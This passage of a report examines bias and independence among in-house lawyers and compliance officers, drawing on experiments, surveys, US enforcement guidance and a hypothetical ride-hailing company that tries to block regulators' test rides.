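The researchers also varied how they paid the agents. Some received a fixed fee, some earned more if their side got a better price, and some hoped for further business from the person they advised. The type of pay did not significantly affect the private valuations. A follow-up experiment with another 112 people gave every agent the same fixed fee and varied personal contact. Some agents never met the buyer or seller they worked for, some sat beside them, and some spent a few minutes getting to know them. Sellers' agents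 again gave higher private valuations than buyers' agents, $16.5 million against $11.3 million, but the level of contact had no significant effect.

The follow-up repeats the main finding with new participants, but the same team ran both experiments, and a repeat by independent researchers would be stronger evidence. The findings on pay and closeness are much less certain. Each experiment divided 56 agents among six conditions, or about nine in each, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Agents who never met their side had an average bias of $1.4 million, compared with $3.5 million for the rest, but the difference could be due to chance.

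Taken at face value, the results support only part of the case against partnership. They suggest that taking a side is enough to bias someone, even without friendship or a bonus. A lawyer who writes a brief for the deal from headquarters may therefore be as biased as one who sits with the sales team. The partner role would still increase the risk of bias by giving a lawyer more occasions to take a side before she has to judge. In the scanner case, she drafts the agent's contract and negotiates its terms before she decides whether the company should hire him.

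### Professionals and outside lawyers

The agents in these experiments were mostly people in their twenties playing a role for a few dollars, whereas a lawyer is trained and has a professional reputation and a licence to lose. For this reason, Moore and colleagues had also tested 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms. Nine later withdrew their answers. The auditors read five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company in each case had hired them as its auditor, and the other half imagined that they worked for an outside investor.

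Auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for those working for the investor. Age and experience made no difference. The gap is modest, and this time nobody paid the participants for accuracy. But the auditors had reason to watch for bias, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, which had collapsed after a conviction for obstructing justice.

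Carnegie Mellon University reports that the economist George Loewenstein and his colleagues found motivated bias among doctors and financial planners, although that research concerned their views of conflict-of-interest policies. None of these experiments tested practising company lawyers, so applying the findings to them is an inference, though a reasonable one.

In a 1995 survey of 787 lawyers that Kim cites, 20 per cent of those at firms with more than a hundred lawyers said they had at some time refused an assignment because it conflicted with their personal values, compared with 9 per cent of inside lawyers. The difference could mean that employment makes lawyers less willing to refuse, but an inside lawyer may also change a plan early enough that she never needs to turn it down. The figures also don't show how often either group refused illegal work, since work that offends a lawyer's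 values is often legal.

Outside lawyers have their own reasons to go along with a client. As Gilson argued, companies can now easily replace a reluctant firm. *Professional Independence and the Corporate Lawyer* describes the profession's move from a "club" to a "market", which has pushed business lawyers towards the narrowest view of what they owe the law. Langevoort suggested in 2012 that outside lawyers may even be taking their standards from in-house lawyers. At General Motors, outside lawyers warned that the company's inaction could look "egregious", but they could not order a recall. Muir was the payday lender's general counsel for about six months, and becoming its outside lawyer did not stop him.

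Kim herself has come to rate in-house lawyers more highly. In *Do Lawyers Make Good Gatekeepers?*, Kim (2021) calls general counsel "effective (albeit conflicted) gatekeepers" and finds outside lawyers less likely to press clients to comply, in a passage quoted in *Professor Asks The Wrong Question About Lawyers' Role*. But she adds that general counsel tolerate a good deal of aggressive and perhaps unethical conduct.

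### Why many lawyers still refuse

Many inside lawyers do stop unlawful plans, which Kim and Langevoort need to explain if these pressures are so strong. Part of the explanation is that pressure makes a refusal less likely but does not rule it out. The auditors who imagined working for the company still rejected its accounts about 70 per cent of the time, in cases the researchers had chosen because the rules were unclear. A clear rule leaves a lawyer less room to persuade herself that a plan complies. Her judgement should therefore rarely erode when managers propose something plainly illegal, such as dividing a market with a competitor, and erode more often when they propose using a questionable agent or an optimistic valuation.

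This prediction is useful because someone could check it. Without a checkable prediction, a supporter of the theory could put every failure down to strong pressure and every refusal down to weak pressure. Kim's figures on reporting also fit more than one explanation. Since 1995, auditors have had a legal duty to tell the SEC about certain violations that their clients fail to correct. By 2003 they had made only 29 reports, although almost 12,000 public companies were registered at the end of 1999. Kim takes this as evidence that watchdogs seldom become too aggressive. It could also mean that most clients gave way before a report was necessary. Kim acknowledges another possible reading, that it is futile to make professionals act as gatekeepers, but she replies that nobody has found an ideal gatekeeper and that lawyers are at least good at recognising violations.

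### What would reduce the distortion

Kim proposed three reforms in 2005. A committee of independent directors would oversee the legal department. The law would protect lawyers from retaliation and let them reveal a client's confidences when suing over it. Companies would limit how much of their own stock they pay inside lawyers, or design stock awards to reduce the conflict of interest.

Hamermesh preferred gentler measures, such as encouraging chief executives to consult independent directors when they choose a general counsel and set her pay. Kim objects that most of his proposals only "encourage" people, and that Enron had adopted nearly all the recommended governance practices of its day, including an audit committee of independent directors. The objection is fair, but it also applies to part of Kim's own plan, because Enron's independent directors were ineffective and a committee of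 similar directors would have been little help to a general counsel.

The sources disagree more sharply about punishment. Schaefer wants serious consequences for lawyers who fail to protect companies from liability for crime and fraud, along with training in countering bias and reminders of whom the lawyer is there to protect. Moore and colleagues doubt that heavier penalties do much, because deterrence depends on people knowing when they are biased. Penalties are also remote and uncertain, while a client's displeasure is immediate. Disclosing a conflict of interest is not a reliable alternative, since research summarised in Ethical Systems' *Conflicts of Interest* found that disclosure often failed to protect people from biased advice and sometimes made matters worse.

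Kim's first two reforms, like most of Heineman's safeguards, would do little for a lawyer who has spent two months negotiating the agent's contract and now sincerely believes his fee is reasonable. In her case, the experiments suggest letting someone who has never worked on the deal decide whether to hire the agent.

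## The case for separate compliance officers, and what reporting lines change

The surest way to have an outsider judge a deal is to give the job to someone who takes no part in deals. Supporters of the third position would give it to a chief compliance officer who works outside the legal department and can go directly to the board. In the hospital scanner case, she would have no stake in the agent's contract, but she might never hear about his friend in the ministry. The most influential supporter of separation is HHS OIG, the inspector general's office at the US Department of Health and Human Services, which investigates fraud in government health programmes.

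A compliance officer's reporting line doesn't determine whether she works on deals. She can report to the general counsel and work on none, or report to the chief executive and still sit on a deal team. The experiments on taking sides support keeping her off deals, but the case for keeping her out of the legal department rests on other arguments, mostly about the lawyer's duty to defend the company.

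### Why the company's lawyer may be the wrong person

Suppose an internal review finds that agents in three countries have received unexplained offshore payments. A compliance officer would want to warn the sales managers, change the checks on new agents and perhaps report the payments to the authorities. A lawyer who expects a lawsuit would want few people to see the findings, because sharing them widely can forfeit attorney-client privilege and help the company's opponents. Both have good reasons, but someone who holds both jobs may put the legal defence first, because preventive work rarely has deadlines as a lawsuit does.

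Privilege also gives companies a reason to put lawyers in charge of investigations. In a 2014 case about the military contractor Kellogg Brown & Root, a federal appeals court held that privilege can cover an investigation under a compliance programme if one of the investigation's significant purposes was to obtain legal advice. But a company can keep the two offices separate and still get this protection, because the compliance officer can ask the legal department to lead investigations that are likely to end in court.

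The lawyer's loyalty to her client causes a related difficulty. Henning, in *The New Corporate Gatekeeper*, describes the traditional view of the lawyer as a zealous advocate who owes outsiders very little beyond not helping the client commit a crime. He thinks an advocate can plausibly act as a gatekeeper on a transaction, since making sure the deal is lawful is part of her work and usually serves the company. He sees more conflict between the two roles when the authorities expect her to look for misconduct and report it to them. He argues that this puts in-house lawyers in an almost untenable position, because it assumes they are independent of management, and they may not be.

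Supporters of separation can answer that the lawyer should defend the company while someone else looks for violations. This removes the conflict between those two tasks, but the compliance officer still depends on her employer. Henning quotes John Coffee's theory that a gatekeeper protects a reputation built with many clients, and so has little reason to sacrifice it for one of them. A compliance officer, like an in-house lawyer, has only one client, and she usually lacks the lawyer's duty to take violations to the board. Her independence therefore depends heavily on who can appraise and dismiss her.

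Another argument is that lawyers ask what is legal when compliance should ask what is right. Langevoort (2017), in *Cultures of Compliance*, offers an economic version. Regulators miss many violations and punish others lightly, so a company that cares only about profit would spend less on preventing violations than if it had to pay for all the harm they caused. Its managers may want to spend even less if a bribe earns them a bonus this year and the company pays the fine after they have left.

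Langevoort argues that compliance programmes have mostly tried to protect companies from such managers. This protection can raise precautions to the level that suits shareholders, but not necessarily further. The remaining gap may be large. He cites an estimate by Jonathan Karpoff and colleagues that, at current rates of detection, the average penalty for foreign bribery was nine times too low compared with the expected gains.

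A lawyer who sees her job as limiting the company's legal exposure has little reason to close that gap, and sometimes has a reason not to look. An American company can be criminally liable for an employee's misconduct even if the company made reasonable efforts to prevent it. A thorough review may therefore create liability by uncovering a violation that would otherwise stay hidden.

This argument is weaker against Heineman's lawyer-statesman, who asks whether a plan is right as well as legal. A separate office also does not guarantee higher standards, since the same company pays for it. Langevoort notes that compliance staff have an interest in bigger budgets and higher status. He quotes one unusually candid officer who knew the company's programme was large but did not know whether it worked.

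### What American authorities ask for

In its November 2023 general guidance, HHS OIG asks health-care companies to separate compliance from the legal department and the business. The compliance officer should report to the board, or to the chief executive with direct and independent access to the board. She should not lead the legal or finance department, report to either, give legal or financial advice, or supervise anyone who does. She should have no responsibility for patient care, billing or claims, and HHS OIG warns that involvement in contracting can create a conflict. Compliance should be her only job whenever possible.

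HHS OIG still wants the compliance officer to build productive working relationships with other leaders and to advise the chief executive and the board on the compliance risks of strategic decisions. She should also chair a compliance committee of department heads, which can include sales and marketing, and the company should consider members' attendance and contributions when it sets their pay. Much of this resembles the access Heineman wants for the general counsel. The main difference is that the compliance officer is there as a guardian and has no part in making the deal.

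The compliance officer should be able to read any relevant document and interview anyone connected with the company, which helps her detect problems. The board should meet her at least quarterly and reserve part of each meeting for a discussion without managers, which helps her escalate those problems. HHS OIG, like Heineman, wants these private sessions held on a regular schedule so that none arouses suspicion.

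The guidance is less helpful on the power to refuse. The main responsibilities it gives the compliance officer include investigating problems and recommending corrective action, but not approving or blocking transactions. A company could follow this advice closely and still have a well-informed, independent officer who cannot stop the agent's contract.

Companies can also reject the advice without breaking the law. In *Risk Managers Valued in Compliance Program Guidance from OIG*, a commentator named Sumner says that health-care organisations often ask whether their general counsel can double as compliance officer, and that no clear legal mandate prevents it. HHS OIG can still put pressure on companies, because it can exclude them from federal health programmes and it resolves some cases through corporate integrity agreements, in which a company accepts compliance duties and monitoring. The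 National Law Review's *DOJ Releases Detailed Criteria Evaluating Compliance Programs* describes OIG's long-standing position, in these agreements and elsewhere, that the compliance officer must not be subordinate to the general counsel.

HHS OIG draws on more than 25 years of monitoring such agreements. That experience deserves some weight, but it comes from companies that had already got into trouble, so it is a poor basis for comparing structures.

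Separation seems to be common in health care but far from universal. *Compliance Officers Should be Independent of Legal Counsel* (Kusserow, 2023) reports that legal counsel oversees the compliance officer at 15 per cent of organisations. Kusserow is a consultant who sells compliance advice and considers the arrangement unacceptable. Morrison's figure for chief legal officers across all industries was 64 per cent. The gap may reflect pressure from HHS OIG, though the two figures come from different surveys and may not measure the same thing. A practitioner writing in Compliance Today (2024) had increasingly heard of companies moving away from separation, with compliance leaders "pushed underneath general counsel".

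Federal prosecutors are more flexible and do not prescribe a structure. The Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) lists questions for them to consider when they assess a company's programme, including whether compliance sits in the legal department, under a business function or in an independent office, and why the company chose that arrangement. They look for compliance staff with enough seniority, resources and autonomy from management, such as direct access to the board or its audit committee, and they adjust their expectations to the company's size and risks.

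Prosecutors ask some questions that would reveal more about erosion than an organisation chart does, such as whether concerns from compliance have ever stopped or changed a deal, how often compliance staff leave, who reviews their performance and whether managers sit in on their meetings with directors. A company that hires an agent abroad must also be ready to explain why it needed him and whether his pay matches his work. The scanner company would struggle to do so if its legal department had approved the 9 per cent fee on the sales manager's word.

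The Justice Department's policy changes in 2025 and 2026 have mainly concerned the rewards for reporting misconduct. The National Law Review's *DOJ Corporate Fraud Enforcement* traces them to a May 2025 memorandum by Matthew Galeotti, then head of the Criminal Division, who wanted to encourage companies to report themselves. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Significant Developments to DOJ Enforcement Priorities* notes that the department still emphasised its evaluation criteria after the change.

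In March 2026 the Department of Justice adopted its first corporate enforcement policy for all its divisions, which excludes certain antitrust violations. *DOJ Issues New Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that prosecutors will decline to charge a company that reports misconduct voluntarily, cooperates fully and fixes the problem in time, unless there are aggravating circumstances. The article lists an independent compliance function among the department's criteria for a good programme.

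The policy also gives companies a reason to escalate warnings quickly. A company can still avoid charges if a whistleblower reaches the department first, but it must report itself within 120 days of receiving the whistleblower's internal report. If the general counsel holds on to a compliance officer's warning while she prepares a defence, the company could miss that deadline. A direct reporting line to the board would reduce this risk, and so would a general counsel who passes warnings on promptly.

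Officials have also kept up pressure over resources. *ECI-CW TPRM 2026* (Appel, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Criminal Division's new head, A. Tysen Duva, said it was critically important for boards and executives to fund compliance amply. In December the Department of Justice (2026) issued guidance for evaluating compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use "Super Intelligence", the government's term for advanced AI. Stephen Weiss, one of the officials behind the guidance, called for companies to limit the authority of AI agents, monitor their effects in real time and welcome independent testing.

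### The three lines model

Many banks and other large companies organise their checks according to the Institute of Internal Auditors' three lines model. The first line is business managers, who are responsible for the risks of their decisions and run the everyday controls. The second line is oversight functions such as compliance and risk management, which set standards and advise and challenge the business. The third line is internal audit, which answers to the board and tests whether the rest of the system works.

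In the scanner case, the sales manager would have to check the agent, and a compliance officer would review his check. Internal auditors might later sample agents' contracts to see whether anyone had done the checks properly.

The model requires internal audit to be independent of management but lets oversight functions remain part of management, so it doesn't settle whether compliance should leave the legal department. When the Institute revised the model in 2020, it dropped "defence" from the name and accepted that a company may blend or separate the work of business managers and oversight staff.

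An embedded lawyer is hard to place in this scheme because she negotiates the agent's terms, which is business work, and also decides whether they are acceptable, which is oversight. If the compliance officer then relies on her approval without looking at the file, the company has only one check, even though its organization chart shows two.

When several groups review the same work, each may also assume that another will catch the problem. Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that this layered model had given banks a misplaced sense of security. It found that responsibilities had blurred and that risk, compliance and audit staff had lacked the status to challenge the people who brought in revenue.

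### What a separate office may lose

Michele DeStefano, a law professor, made the best-known case against separation in *Creating a Culture of Compliance* (2014). Based on interviews with general counsel and compliance officers, she doubted that putting compliance in its own department would create a culture of following the rules. She was questioning an assumption behind much official pressure for separation, that a change in structure will change how employees behave.

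Employees may instead conclude that compliance is now the department's responsibility. The scanner company's sales manager might fill in the agent form, send it off and feel that he had done his part. If he still had to justify the fee himself, he might think harder about what the agent would do for $5.4 million.

Separation can also divide the knowledge needed for a single decision. Whether the agent's contract is lawful depends on who owns the agency, what the fee is for and how anti-bribery law applies to both. If lawyers know some of this and compliance staff know the rest, each office may clear the deal on incomplete facts. The two offices may also compete for budget and influence, or give the sales team conflicting advice, which lets it choose the answer it prefers.

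The most serious worry about a separate compliance office is that its staff will hear about problems late, which is also the worry behind Heineman's case for access. In *Reframing Compliance for a Polarized World*, Baer (2025) describes compliance as a network that depends on personal relationships to carry information between colleagues and up to their superiors. She fears that political polarisation will damage those relationships, and distance between offices could plausibly have a similar effect.

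A company can partly solve this by requiring the compliance officer's approval before anyone signs a deal. The sales team then has a reason to approach her early, since waiting could delay the deal. But a compulsory form collects only answers to the questions on it, and her right to interview people helps only if she already has some reason to ask.

A separate compliance officer can also receive the facts in time and still fail to persuade the chief executive. If managers think she doesn't understand the business, she is in a weak position when she asks him to give up a $60 million contract. She can try to win acceptance by making herself useful to managers, but that brings back some of the partner role that separation was meant to remove.

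DeStefano's interviews are good evidence of how people inside companies think these arrangements work. They are weaker evidence about misconduct, because neither general counsel nor compliance officers are neutral about who should run compliance. Her doubts about official policy are still fair. Langevoort agrees that compliance practices seem to spread more through pressure to conform than through hard evidence of what works.

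A company could try to keep the advantages of both arrangements by having an embedded lawyer help with the deal while a separate officer decides whether to hire the agent. The lawyer would hear about the ministry, and the officer would have no stake in the answer. But the officer would still depend on the lawyer to pass on what she heard. If the lawyer has come to think the agent is respectable, she may leave the remark out of her memo because it no longer seems important. The officer would do better to question the sales team directly than to read only the lawyer's summary.

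### Evidence from controllers and risk officers

Researchers have studied a similar arrangement among business unit controllers, the finance managers who work inside a division. A controller helps the division's managers make decisions, but she also has to give headquarters accurate figures about its performance. Headquarters can emphasise the reporting duty by taking a larger part in directing and appraising her.

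In *Balancing the Dual Responsibilities of Business Unit Controllers*, Maas and Matejka (2009) combined interviews with a survey of 134 controllers. Controllers whose companies put more emphasis on their duty to headquarters reported more role conflict, meaning that people they had to satisfy made incompatible demands. More role conflict went with more misreporting, so a stronger line to headquarters was indirectly linked to the problem it should prevent.

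One explanation is that the controller still works with the division's managers every day. She now has to satisfy headquarters as well as them, and she may keep the peace by letting some doubtful figures through. The same could happen to an embedded lawyer who gains a formal duty to the general counsel but still needs the sales manager's goodwill. At Wells Fargo, whose sales scandal comes up later in this report, the retail bank's risk officer reported mainly to the head of the business she was supposed to check.

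The study doesn't establish that stronger reporting lines to headquarters cause misreporting. Headquarters may supervise divisions more closely when it already distrusts their figures. The controllers also reported both their own role conflict and the misreporting, so an unhappy controller might have given a gloomy answer to both questions. And even if stronger lines indirectly increase misreporting, closer supervision may also deter some managers from asking for false figures. The findings are a reason for caution about divided reporting lines, but they have little bearing on a guardian who works entirely outside the division.

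A study of banks is more encouraging for supporters of separation. In *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better in 2007 and 2008 than banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. They had a higher return on equity and a better return for investors who held their shares through the crisis, though for shareholders this mostly meant smaller losses.

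A risk officer with a line to the board may have been able to warn directors about dangerous loans before the chief executive could soften the message. But a cautious board might choose both safer loans and a more independent risk officer, in which case the reporting line would be a sign of caution, not its cause. The researchers controlled for the chief executive's shareholding and for the board's size and independence. These standard measures of governance mostly had no significant link with better performance, and some were linked with worse performance. This is weak evidence that the reporting line is more than a sign of a well-governed bank, though none of the controls measures a board's appetite for risk.

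The study also measures how well banks survived the crisis, which doesn't show whether they obeyed the law. Many of the loans that ruined banks were legal. A bank that refuses risky business will tend to look good in a crash, but it may earn less than its competitors in the years before. The study therefore gives some support to the idea that a direct line to the board helps a guardian restrain risk, and less to the idea that it prevents misconduct.

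Research on compliance officers provides less evidence, partly because their success is so hard to measure. Baer cites Todd Haugh and Suneal Bedi's point that companies cannot reasonably measure the legal liability they have avoided. Counts of known violations can mislead because a better compliance office may find more of them. Reputation can mislead too. Langevoort recalls that Intel won praise for its aggressive antitrust compliance shortly before it ran into massive antitrust trouble.

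The 2011 study of insider trading that Bagley and Roellig cite avoids some of these difficulties because researchers could observe the trades. But it tested the general counsel's veto, not a reporting line. Reporting to the board gives a guardian someone to appeal to, but she may still need a veto to stop a deal that closes before the board next meets.

Corporate integrity agreements could provide a better test of separation. They have made some companies move compliance out from under the general counsel, so researchers could compare later violations at those companies with violations at similar companies that kept the old structure. But the companies that made the change would also have paid a penalty, accepted outside monitoring and perhaps replaced the managers who caused the trouble, and any of these could explain fewer violations.

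## What in-house advisers trade for influence

Heineman expects that a lawyer who helps the business will earn influence she can later use as a guardian. Researchers have studied parts of this idea through interviews and surveys of in-house lawyers, risk managers and compliance officers. Many of these advisers agree that managers consult people they find helpful and avoid those they find obstructive. They also describe what they do to seem helpful, which sometimes includes softening their advice or keeping an objection to themselves.

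### Cops, counsel and entrepreneurs

*Cops, Counsel, and Entrepreneurs* (Nelson and Nielsen, 2000) is based on mid-1990s interviews with 42 in-house lawyers from 22 large American companies. Most were senior, with 11 in top management and another 19 running legal departments.

The researchers sorted the lawyers into three types. A cop gives only legal advice, checks whether managers comply, and can say no to them or take the matter to their superiors. An entrepreneur also advises on business decisions and markets the legal department to managers as a source of value. Counsel mostly give legal advice but also make business or ethical suggestions. Cops made up 17 per cent of the group, entrepreneurs 33 per cent and counsel 50 per cent. Counsel were the largest group partly because they included everyone who didn't clearly meet the criteria for the other two.

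These shares are a rough guide at best. About half the lawyers worked for one financial company, given the pseudonym Alphacorp. Its managers favoured entrepreneurial lawyers. The same lawyer could also act as a cop in one situation and an entrepreneur in another.

One of the entrepreneurs, a general counsel not yet 40, expected to run his company some day. He compared himself with his former boss, Bill, who had been the company's conscience and was unpopular because he often played devil's advocate. A senior executive said that nobody had ever considered Bill for corporate secretary, although he was the natural choice. The story suggests that frequent objections can keep a lawyer from being promoted, but the man who told it by then held a position parallel to Bill's and expected to rise above him.

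Cops could also reach senior positions. Nelson and Nielsen's model of a cop, the legal chief of a chemicals company, sat on its board and executive committee. He had already had a distinguished career in government and private practice, and he thought the company had hired him for his independence. His influence came at least partly from the reputation he had earned elsewhere, and Heineman also tells general counsel to build such a reputation.

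Across the whole sample, top management had the same mix of cops, counsel and entrepreneurs as the other ranks. These figures show no advantage for entrepreneurs, though eleven people are too few to rule one out. At Alphacorp, however, the higher-ranked lawyers were more entrepreneurial than their subordinates.

Rank made a clearer difference to lawyers' authority over legal risk. Ten of the 11 lawyers in top management said they made the final decision on whether the company should take a legal risk, compared with 35 per cent of the others. These are the lawyers' own claims, and some may have overstated their power, but they suggest that being in top management gives a lawyer more say over risk, whichever type she is.

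### How lawyers avoid being obstacles

Eighteen of the 42 lawyers said they marketed the law and lawyers to their colleagues, and 13 of them said this affected how they gave legal advice. They wanted managers to keep consulting them, and one said that at his company it was "a no-no to say no". Many worried that executives would come to see the legal department as expendable.

The 13 lawyers may have changed their advice in different ways. A lawyer can make her advice more welcome by opening with a lawful alternative instead of a warning, which may simply be good advice. She can also make it more welcome by leaving the warning out, which is erosion if she does it to please a manager.

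The lawyers had practical reasons to worry about looking obstructive. One told Nelson and Nielsen that if managers saw the legal staff as cops, they would go elsewhere or do the deal without a lawyer. Others had watched managers take a question to whichever lawyer had a lenient reputation, a practice the lawyers called forum shopping. This can weaken a legal department even if none of its lawyers changes her views, because fewer managers consult the strict ones.

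Managers at Alphacorp openly described choosing lawyers this way. One wanted a "hard-line" lawyer for a difficult negotiation with another company and a gentler one for a friendly renewal, which seems sensible. Another went to a lawyer the researchers call Attorney X when he wanted to do something new. Earlier legal advice had been that he couldn't set up a subsidiary that was more commercially aggressive than its wholesome parent company, but Attorney X found a way to do it.

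Attorney X also helped when managers wanted to use customers' financial information for purposes unrelated to why the company had collected it. Other lawyers said the rules prevented this and it was pointless to try to change them. Attorney X asked the regulator for a different interpretation. Asking a regulator openly is legitimate, and nothing in the account suggests that he broke the law. But managers who could choose him had less reason to listen to his more cautious colleagues, and Nelson and Nielsen expect cops at such a company to change or be left behind.

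Another case at Alphacorp supports Heineman's view. A mid-level executive thought the company had an ethical duty to tell another firm that it was also negotiating with someone else, but the president of his subsidiary refused. The executive then went to a lawyer, Attorney Y, who raised the issue in a memo on a matter he was already handling, without presenting it as a legal opinion. The company eventually told the other firm. A lawyer who dealt only with legal questions would have had no reason to raise the issue, and the executive might not have thought to ask one.

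### The tournament of influence

In a larger study in England and Wales, Richard Moorhead, Steven Vaughan and Cristina Godinho interviewed 67 in-house lawyers and senior compliance staff and surveyed 400 in-house lawyers in business, government and the non-profit sector. Moorhead and Vaughan summarise the study in *The Tournament of Influence* (2019), an article in The Practice, a Harvard Law School magazine.

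Moorhead and Vaughan use the term "tournament" for in-house lawyers' constant work to stay among the people managers listen to. A lawyer has to show her value in each piece of work and avoid saying no too often. When the stakes are high, she may need strong standing and allies elsewhere in the company before she can refuse her employer. Heineman makes a similar argument, but Moorhead and Vaughan pay more attention to how she gains that standing.

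One interviewee described "shouty man syndrome". The lawyers may agree on the right course, but then a manager shouts that the matter is urgent and asks why legal is being so difficult. Too often the lawyers end up helping the manager, even though they know it is the wrong answer in the long term.

Lawyers can also avoid saying no without openly approving anything. They can frame the facts to make a legal test easier to meet, ask a question unlikely to lead to a no, or mention a reservation without pressing it. Moorhead and Vaughan suggest that a lawyer might do this because she finds the risk tolerable, is saving her influence for a more important fight, or wants people to think she is useful.

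Saving influence can be a good strategy, but it is hard to distinguish from gradually giving in. In the hospital scanner case, the lawyer could let the agent's contract through and tell herself that she is protecting her credibility for a worse deal. If she keeps doing this, her record will look the same as that of a lawyer who has lost the will to refuse.

The survey shows how common some of these attitudes are:

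| What in-house lawyers agreed with | Share |
|---|---|
| Achieving what the organisation wants has to be their main priority | 65% |
| Lawyers should identify loopholes that benefit the business | 36% |
| An emphasis on commercial awareness sometimes inhibits lawyers in their role | 30% |
| Commercial desirability matters more than professional legal judgement when the two are in tension | 12% |
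| Lawyers should avoid saying no, even with no lawful alternative to suggest | 9% |

The 65 per cent who put the organisation's wishes first are less alarming than they may sound, because serving a client is a large part of any lawyer's job. But in England and Wales, a lawyer's duty to protect the rule of law and the administration of justice comes before the client's interests, and many in-house lawyers seem to reverse that order.

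Even if only nine per cent of lawyers will avoid saying no to an unlawful plan, this could matter a great deal in a company where managers can choose their lawyer. If the legal department is large, a manager may only need to find one such lawyer. A company can limit this risk by assigning lawyers centrally or by requiring a second lawyer to approve certain deals.

Access also did not guarantee that managers took the advice. Almost half the lawyers said their organisation had acted against legal advice on important matters. Some of that advice was probably just cautious, and managers are entitled to take lawful risks. Even so, this finding is a reason to doubt that being present when managers make a decision gives a lawyer much control over it.

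About 40 per cent of the in-house lawyers surveyed said their organisation at least sometimes asked them to advise on ethically or legally debatable actions, and about 10 per cent said this happened frequently. TheLawyerMag's *Many in-house counsel don’t see eye to eye with businesses* cites a later report on the research, in which 26 per cent saw tension between how they and their business respected the duty to uphold the rule of law. That report used the same 400 survey responses and 67 interviews, so it does not independently confirm the earlier results.

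Some organisations seemed to value independence for its own sake. Interviewees from sectors with a history of scandals were more likely to think that their employer recognised and valued it. A lawyer in such a company may have less need to win influence by being agreeable, although the company may have learned to value independence only after a scandal.

### Commercial awareness and exploiting uncertainty

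Moorhead and his colleagues also asked how the lawyers saw their role. They measured five "role orientations", which a lawyer can hold at the same time and in different strengths:

- Commercial: she adds value, gives business as well as legal advice, and cares whether the organisation succeeds.
- Ethical: she advises on what is right as well as what is legal, and takes the lead on what is right when the law is uncertain.
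- Independent: her judgement is independent, and others see it that way.
- Neutral adviser: she gives advice, but the organisation decides.
- Exploiting uncertainty: she treats unclear law as an opening for the business rather than as a reason for care.

The lawyers agreed most strongly with the commercial orientation, followed by the ethical and independent ones, and somewhat less with the neutral adviser role. They were divided on exploiting uncertainty but leaned towards rejecting it. Most therefore combined parts of the cop, counsel and entrepreneur roles.

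The researchers could not observe misconduct, so they used two standard psychological tests as substitutes. Their survey report, *Mapping the moral compass*, defines moral attentiveness as how far people notice moral problems and deal with them as such. It defines moral disengagement as how far people are inclined to behave unethically without feeling distress, which they might do by telling themselves that everyone in their industry does the same. Lawyers Weekly reports that Moorhead and Vaughan chose these tests because other researchers had repeatedly used them to predict misconduct.

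Lawyers who saw exploiting uncertainty as part of their job had a weaker ethical inclination on average, as measured by the two tests, and this was the clearest warning sign. The commercial orientation had mixed effects. Moorhead and Vaughan think it may make lawyers more likely to miss ethical problems, but conclude that legal ingenuity may be riskier than the wish to be commercial. Lawyers strongly committed to independence and ethics had a stronger ethical inclination.

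If these results are right, a company could let its lawyers get involved in the business and watch what they do when the law is unclear. The scanner company's lawyer can want the contract, understand its finances and suggest selling without the agent. It would be more worrying if she treated the lack of a court ruling on a similar fee as permission to pay it.

The survey does not show whether exploiting uncertainty weakens lawyers' ethics or whether lawyers who already care less about ethics are more willing to do it. The lawyers described both their role and their moral attitudes in the same survey, so their answers may reflect how they like to present themselves. Moorhead and Vaughan also infer behaviour from attitudes when they write that lawyers who exploit uncertainty are probably more inclined to lie and cheat.

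The mixed result for the commercial orientation may also be less reassuring than it looks. Nearly all the lawyers agreed that they should be commercial, so the survey mostly compared very commercial lawyers with fairly commercial ones. That comparison could miss an effect that both groups share.

Lawyers whose teams had a stronger culture of integrity also had a stronger ethical inclination. But most teams offered limited ethics training and held few discussions of professional ethics, even where lawyers reported more pressure. Seven per cent of lawyers never discussed professional ethics with colleagues.

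### A ride-hailing company and its regulator

Moorhead and Vaughan use an imaginary ride-hailing company, Hike, to show how these attitudes could affect legal advice. Its chief executive wants to change the app so that government officials can't book rides, and he asks an in-house lawyer for advice. The change would make it harder for the regulator to test whether Hike obeys the law.

She finds no similar case, but the plan appears to fit the definition of perverting the course of justice, a serious crime. She estimates that a prosecution would have a 51 per cent chance of success. But a prosecution is unlikely, and regulators have usually avoided fights with popular companies like Hike. Hike has a culture of attacking regulation as bad for consumers.

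The answer depends partly on which probability she reports. She thinks a court that heard the case would be slightly more likely than not to find a crime. If she also thinks there is a one in twenty chance that anyone will prosecute, the chance of a conviction is less than 3 per cent. A manager used to weighing commercial risks might accept that. But the figure is low mostly because a crime would probably go unprosecuted, and the plan itself is meant to make checks harder.

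The chief executive then makes it easier for her to give the answer he wants. In one version, he asks only about "clear legal barriers". In another, he wants a yes or no for the board on whether Hike is acting within the law. She could reply that there are no insuperable legal barriers and that it is reasonable to go ahead. She may be able to defend the first claim, since no court has decided the point, but the board would still not learn that she thinks a prosecution would probably succeed.

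A lawyer who sees herself as a neutral adviser may feel she has answered the question and the rest is up to the company. One who likes to exploit uncertainty may see the lack of precedent as good news. An independent lawyer would tell the board about the possible crime, her estimate and the danger to Hike's licence, even though the chief executive said he didn't want detail. Her client is the company, which could suffer badly if he is wrong.

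The problem in this case is mostly escalation. The lawyer has detected the risk and has a report going to the board, so she has the access Heineman wants for her, but the report is of little use if she leaves out what she found. Moorhead and Vaughan note that her choice will also depend on Hike's habits, such as whether its outside directors usually question legal advice. A director could help by asking how likely she thinks the plan is to be a crime.

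Heineman believes companies must obey clear law, whatever they might gain by breaking it. Many of the people Moorhead and his colleagues interviewed did not seem to agree, and were vague about which lines they would not cross. Heineman's rule would also give Hike's lawyer limited help, because the chief executive can say the law isn't clear.

### Lawyers who think like employees

A Canadian survey comes closer to linking lawyers' business work with what they do about a problem. *Ethical Challenges in the Role of In-House Counsel* (Gunz and Gunz, 2019) reports on 484 company lawyers who placed themselves on a scale from "lawyer with captive client" to an employee who happens to have a law degree. Half chose the midpoint, a third leaned towards the lawyer end and 17 per cent leaned towards the employee end.

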